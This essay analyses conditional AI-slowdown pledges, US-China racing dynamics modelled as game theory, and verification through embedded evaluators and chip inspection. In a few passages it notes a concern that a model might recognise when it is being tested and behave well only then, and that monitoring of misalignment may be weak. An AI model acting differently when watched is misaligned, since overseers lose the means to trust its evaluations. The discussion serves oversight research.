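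In November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed an agreement that would be easier to verify. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model and ban some dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify what they were used for. The limits would apply from the start, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular model was dangerous, but they would also stop some harmless projects. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

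Nolan reported that some experts favour a deal modelled on nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification. But an arms control treaty can stall if specific states must ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 listed states have ratified it. The United States and China both signed but never ratified, so three decades later the treaty is still not in force. Fewer states could block an AI treaty that required only those two countries to join, but either could still do so alone.

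### Should restraint wait for China?

Amodei partly accepts the usual objection to slowing down, that China would catch up or take the lead. Kowalski (2026), in *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China Joins*, reports that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China but rates the chance of one as very low. He thinks neither Anthropic nor the United States should stop alone. China's participation is the clearest condition about another state that any of the executives has attached to a pause. Amodei's conditional support is more consistent with his view that a pause is infeasible than with his view, in the second essay, that it is also undesirable.

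In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei argues the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting its access to advanced chips. On this view, American companies can use part of their lead to work on safety without asking China for anything. But if Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, a slowdown of several years would far exceed that lead.

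Lifland thinks safety requires several years, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He therefore considers an international agreement probably necessary. He would reverse the usual order by having the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He thinks American developers should resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

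Amodei's position works like a matching clause, under which the United States pauses if China does. Lifland's works like an escape clause, under which the United States pauses now and resumes if China refuses to do the same. While China's intentions are unclear, American companies would continue development under Amodei's rule and pause under Lifland's. Lifland's version also deals with a problem of trust, since China has good reason to doubt that the United States would ever stop, but little reason to doubt that it would race if it had to.

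Pausing first risks giving China time to catch up. The decision to resume would also be contentious, because companies that wanted to restart would have reason to say the talks had failed, and those opposed could keep asking for another month.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on the training delay, used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If rapid development had an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60 percent with a competitor in the lead, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

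That conclusion assumes that nobody else would stop. Suppose that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, and that stopping alone persuades the others with probability *q*. Stopping is then better if 95*q* + 60(1 − *q*) exceeds 80, which happens when *q* is above about 57 percent. Few people would put the chance of persuading every American and Chinese competitor that high. But this calculation is for a permanent stop. A company or country that could resume after three months would lose much less if nobody joined it, so a far smaller chance of success could justify the attempt.

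The 80 and 60 percent figures are also a company's judgment of itself and its rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a Chinese developer could each make the same calculation with itself as the careful leader. All three would then refuse to stop first, although at most one could be right that it was the safest.

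## Where the climate experience applies to AI and where it does not

Whether a developer should slow down first depends on how its rivals would respond. Governments have faced a similar question about emissions since the 1990s. Much of what they learned applies to AI, but the two fields differ in what a party gains by not cooperating, how many parties there are, how much they can observe of each other's actions and how fast each field changes.

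| | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking ranks | Avoids the cost of cutting emissions | Customers, investors and a technical lead |
| Number of parties | Nearly 200 states | A handful of leading developers |
| What outsiders can see | Most emissions, approximately | Released models and data centres, but little of the training or safeguards |
| Usual pace | New plans every five years | New models every few months |

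### A threat developers would be happy to carry out

The EU struggled to make its threat to withhold an extra emissions cut believable, but rivals would readily believe an AI developer's threat to speed up, because moving faster brings the developer revenue and recruits. Retaliation is also better targeted in AI, since a developer that releases a better model takes customers from the rival that provoked it, while extra emissions harm every country.

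The same private gain makes restraint harder to keep up. A developer that already wants to speed up can use punishment as an excuse, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it is punishing them or pursuing its own interests. Speeding up takes sales from the rival, but it may also raise the risk of a catastrophe for everyone.

Anthropic has faced this pressure. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a critic from an AI policy group, listed company actions that he thought fitted badly with its calls for caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down, but accepted that the company could have handled the comment better. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic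 a lot commercially, such as its strict filters against biological weapons.

But he defended the idea behind the comment. He wrote that the forces that make other companies copy good practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". On this theory, even a developer that cares only about safety has a reason to keep up, whereas the EU never had to emit more to keep its influence in climate talks.

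### Two developers over six periods

Suppose developers A and B each choose between restraint and racing in each period. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a single period this is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each get 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 4.

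Over six periods, B can do better by publishing a rule that it will restrain itself until it detects that A is racing, and then race for the rest of the game. If A restrains itself throughout, it gets 4 in each period, for a total of 24. If A races from the start and B takes *d* periods to notice, A gets 5 in each of those periods and 2 in each of the others, for a total of 12 + 3*d*.

| Periods before B detects cheating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
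|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's total from cheating | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

Cheating from the start is therefore worthwhile only if detection takes more than four periods. The threat is credible, because once A is racing, B gets 2 by racing too and only 1 by waiting.

The rule gives less protection near the end. A gains by cheating if detection takes more than two thirds of the remaining periods. In the last period A always gains by cheating, because B has no time to respond. If B expects A to race in the last period, B has reason to race then as well, which leaves A with nothing to lose by racing in the period before. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier period can lead both sides to race from the first period.

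Climate talks have no last period, but a race to build powerful AI might. If the first developer to automate its own research gained a lead that nobody could close, its rivals would have no later chance to punish it for cheating. Uncertainty about when the race will end helps deter cheating. Suppose the race has the same chance of ending after each period. If A cheats, it gains 1 in each period before B notices and loses 2 in each period afterwards, so A doesn't benefit from cheating if the chance that the race will still be on when B finds out is at least one in three.

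B's evidence also has to be good enough to avoid false alarms. If B has a 10 percent chance in each period of wrongly concluding that A is cheating, it has a 47 percent chance of doing so at least once in six periods. Both developers would then race even though neither had broken the deal. B could return to restraint after a short punishment, which would limit the damage from a mistake but also weaken the deterrent against cheating.

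### When assurance is enough

Now suppose that a developer racing against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because rushing makes it more likely to lose control of its own model. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by doing the same and only 3 by racing, so B no longer needs to threaten A to keep it from racing.

Racing is still the best reply to racing, since it yields 2 rather than 1. Both developers may therefore race if each expects the other to, even though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. A should restrain itself if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. In a single period of the original version, A should race even if it is certain that B will restrain itself, because it would still gain 1 by racing.

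Researchers disagree about which version describes AI. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race much like the original one. The first team to finish gains a very powerful technology, so each team is tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on role-playing exercises about the future of AI, in which races developed among companies, among state-backed companies and among states. It attributes the temptation to race to the potentially enormous returns in money, power and control. Karnofsky's worry that some companies would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity also fits the original version.

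*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma because building it would endanger the builder. In its example, the United States believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead. China's attempt would end in either loss of control or a decisive Chinese military advantage, which the example treats as equally bad for the United States. On these assumptions, racing makes sense for the United States only if its own attempt has less than a 20 percent chance of ending as badly.

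*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by ranking the outcomes for a leading nation. From best to worst, they are nobody racing, racing alone, both sides racing, and holding back while the other side races. This ranking depends on nations recognising how dangerous a race would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the example, self-interest could lead both developers to hold back even without assurance if a race between them gave each a payoff below 1, because each would then do better by holding back whatever the other did.

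Beliefs can decide the outcome of a trust dilemma. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and says only Washington appears to be promoting that idea. If American officials convince themselves and China that nobody will hold back, they could cause a race that neither country wanted.

The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different decisions. A company deciding whether to release its next model can expect a lot of revenue and perhaps only a small risk of catastrophe, most of which other people would bear, so its payoffs probably match the original version. A government deciding whether to let anyone build superintelligence has far more to lose from an accident and much less to gain from a few months of sales. The case for a trust dilemma is therefore stronger for governments than for companies.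 But it still depends on how likely leaders think loss of control is, and someone who thinks their own country would build the technology safely will assign a payoff of 5 where others assign a 3.

### Few developers, but billions of people at risk

AI developers should find it easier to cooperate because there are few of them. Each can follow what its rivals are doing, and any one developer's promise makes a visible difference to the whole. Houskeeper thinks an agreement held together only by the fear of its collapse can work in a small group if members give up little by cooperating. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely. A single assessor can also cover much of the field. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they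 use internally.

In climate policy, having fewer countries would also weaken the incentive to free ride. If only two countries shared the benefits in the ten-country example, each would get 5 from its own cut, which costs 4, so each would make the cut without an agreement. Having fewer AI developers would not have the same effect, because nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm works for none of them. Even a company with no rivals could take more risk than the public would accept.

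The group of AI developers also changes much faster than the group of states. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They included Inflection AI, which had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft, but not DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised its American rivals eight months later. A promise that depends on "all competitors" can therefore fail because of a company that hardly anyone had heard of when the promise was made.

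### What rivals can see from outside

The EU could declare its condition unmet partly because nobody had defined comparable effort, but governments seldom have to rely entirely on what another country reports about its emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels depend closely on how much coal, oil and gas a country burns, and researchers can check official figures against production and trade statistics. Satellites can detect large methane leaks. Estimates of emissions from forests and farming are much less certain.

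Atmospheric measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years, although no country admitted to making it. The next year, researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without needing access to any factories. The Chinese government cracked down on producers, and emissions fell.

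AI training is harder to observe than greenhouse gas emissions. Satellite images show new data centres, and their power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips they can run. But the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run experiments, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Outsiders can test a released model and try to get around its filters, but they cannot test a model that a company uses only internally or observe how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

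Limited information about competitors matters most for the promises in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, which take effect only on clear or strong evidence about competitors. The company can examine its own models but has to infer most of what its competitors are doing from public reports and products.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposed solution is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In his first essay, he calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work.

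Sizov (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

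METR's earlier reviews show how much the evidence can fall short. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. One concern was that the model might have recognised when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

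On 20 October, METR published another assessment, which predated the new access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

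Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

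A rival with a matching clause could make little use of this result, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities rather than strong safeguards and will stop applying as the models improve. Based on this review, Anthropic might have had trouble meeting the standard its own clause sets for competitors.

It can remain unclear whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, even after outsiders have examined the company's own evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

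### Evidence that competitors are not allowed to see

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had a more basic problem. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment it could redact anything non-public, which was much broader than the categories Sizov describes.

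The reason for the redactions is understandable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, and rivals would want to know how. But a reciprocal promise depends on competitors being able to check each other, and these redactions are meant specifically to keep evidence from competitors.

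The evaluator could get around this by seeing everything and telling rivals only whether the condition has been met. If METR worked inside both A and B, it could report that each was still restraining itself while keeping their training methods confidential. The developers would have to trust METR's judgment, and METR has acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

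Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to rely on such verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore recommends that evaluators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

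Publication would let competitors copy a safety method and test whether it works on their own models. Scientists who don't profit from faster progress could join the debate over standards, and readers could judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to the company. Cotra says companies have tried to share such evidence privately and found it very difficult, partly for legal reasons.

However, more openness can also make AI development less safe. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know more about each other's capabilities take more risks. A developer that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. This suggests that evaluators should share evidence about safeguards more freely than evidence about how close each company is to its next breakthrough, although a single experiment often reveals both.

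There is also no settled system for funding evaluators, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, and there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The paper says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator hoping for another contract could also be reluctant to give bad news. Even so, the arrangement is an improvement on the one Williams and Freund criticised earlier in the year, under which Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

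### Counting chips and checking what they do

A promise not to train models above a certain size may be easier to verify than a promise to train them safely. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers how technical checks on chips could support a deal between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, or self-regulation by companies. It cites a proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

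The researcher Yonadav Shavit outlined one method for checking how AI models are trained in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a small record of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the records and ask the developer for details of the training runs that produced them. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to check those details.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 95 percent chance of not having been used in the run, so the chance that a sample of 60 includes no chip that was used is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Inspectors who checked 60 chips would therefore find evidence of the run about 95 percent of the time, if the records were reliable.

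They would also need to know where all the chips were, because a state could hide one data centre and still pass every inspection of its other data centres. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit would become less effective each year. The records would show how large a training run was, but not whether the finished model was safe.

The conditions that developers attach to their promises therefore differ greatly in how well anyone could verify them:

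| Condition | How a rival could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Others have stopped large training runs | Chip inspections and power use | Hidden data centres and smaller runs |
| Another developer has a dangerous model | Tests on released models, evaluators for internal ones | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Another developer has strong safeguards | Attempts to get around them, reports by evaluators | Methods of attack that nobody has tried |
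| Another developer's weights are secure | Security audits | Thefts that left no trace |

Existing clauses mostly concern dangerous models and safeguards. Whether others have stopped large training runs is the condition inspectors could check most objectively, but it appears mainly in proposals for treaties.

### Months instead of five-year cycles

The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would be too slow for AI. METR reviewed a Risk Report that described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Its two reviews appeared in October and November, 97 and 113 days after that date, and Anthropic had released a newer model in the meantime.

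In the two-developer example, detection has to take less than two thirds of the remaining time. If each period is a month, the six periods match the shorter end of Amodei's estimate that a group of AI agents could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. Evidence arriving after 113 days would come near the end of the fourth month, barely in time to deter a developer from cheating. METR wasn't looking for a breach of an agreement in those reviews. Evaluators with permanent access might notice one within days, but they would still have to convince a rival that it had happened.

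Scientists took about five years to notice the new CFC-11 emissions, but the ozone layer will take decades to recover, so there was still plenty of time to respond. For carbon dioxide, however, governments lack a response that hurts the offender more than everyone else. AI developers have such a response but may not have time to use it.

One advantage of AI's speed is that a developer can resume a paused training run fairly quickly, whereas a closed coal plant is expensive to reopen. Two developers could therefore agree to pause training for two weeks at a time and renew the pause only if both had kept to it, which would limit how much either would lose if the other cheated. This would not work for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward.

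A treaty would also need rules for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses exit and cites, among other sources, the Paris Agreement and the 1972 US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defences. A country must give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement, while the missile treaty required six months, which the United States gave in December 2001. For AI, six months' notice would give other members time to prepare, but it might be longer than the lead a cautious country was trying to protect.

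### Is the Paris Agreement a good model for AI?

Researchers looking for precedents for AI governance often mention climate institutions but seldom mention pledge and review. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals that borrow from arms control, the UN's aviation agency, the physics laboratory CERN and the IPCC. The IPCC assesses climate science and has no role in making governments' pledges. AI already has a rough equivalent in the *International AI Safety Report*, and 33 countries contributed to its January 2025 edition.

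*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the most direct comparison, drawing both models and warnings from climate policy. Its most positive example is the Montreal Protocol, which it says benefited from scientific agreement on the danger, substitutes, and aid. Governments could similarly share research on AI safety and compensate countries or companies that safety rules put at a disadvantage.

But the same work warns that AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition, so it may need new institutions. The point about diversity seems at odds with the small number of frontier developers, but it makes more sense for a broader agreement that also covers chipmakers, cloud providers and anyone who modifies a freely available model.

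AI also lacks two of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol. There is no consensus on its dangers comparable to the consensus on ozone depletion, and critics of the nuclear analogy point out that there is none comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Companies also have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, whereas refrigerator manufacturers could buy a different coolant.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) objects that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, and recommends a conditional treaty instead. Arms control offers more useful precedents for such a treaty than the Paris Agreement does, because countries in arms control agreements had to find out whether a rival was secretly gaining an advantage. The Paris Agreement is the better model for routine reporting, because countries use common tables to report their emissions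 and progress. AI companies each choose their own format and timing, so a developer that wanted to match its rivals would first have to work out whether their reports described the same thing.
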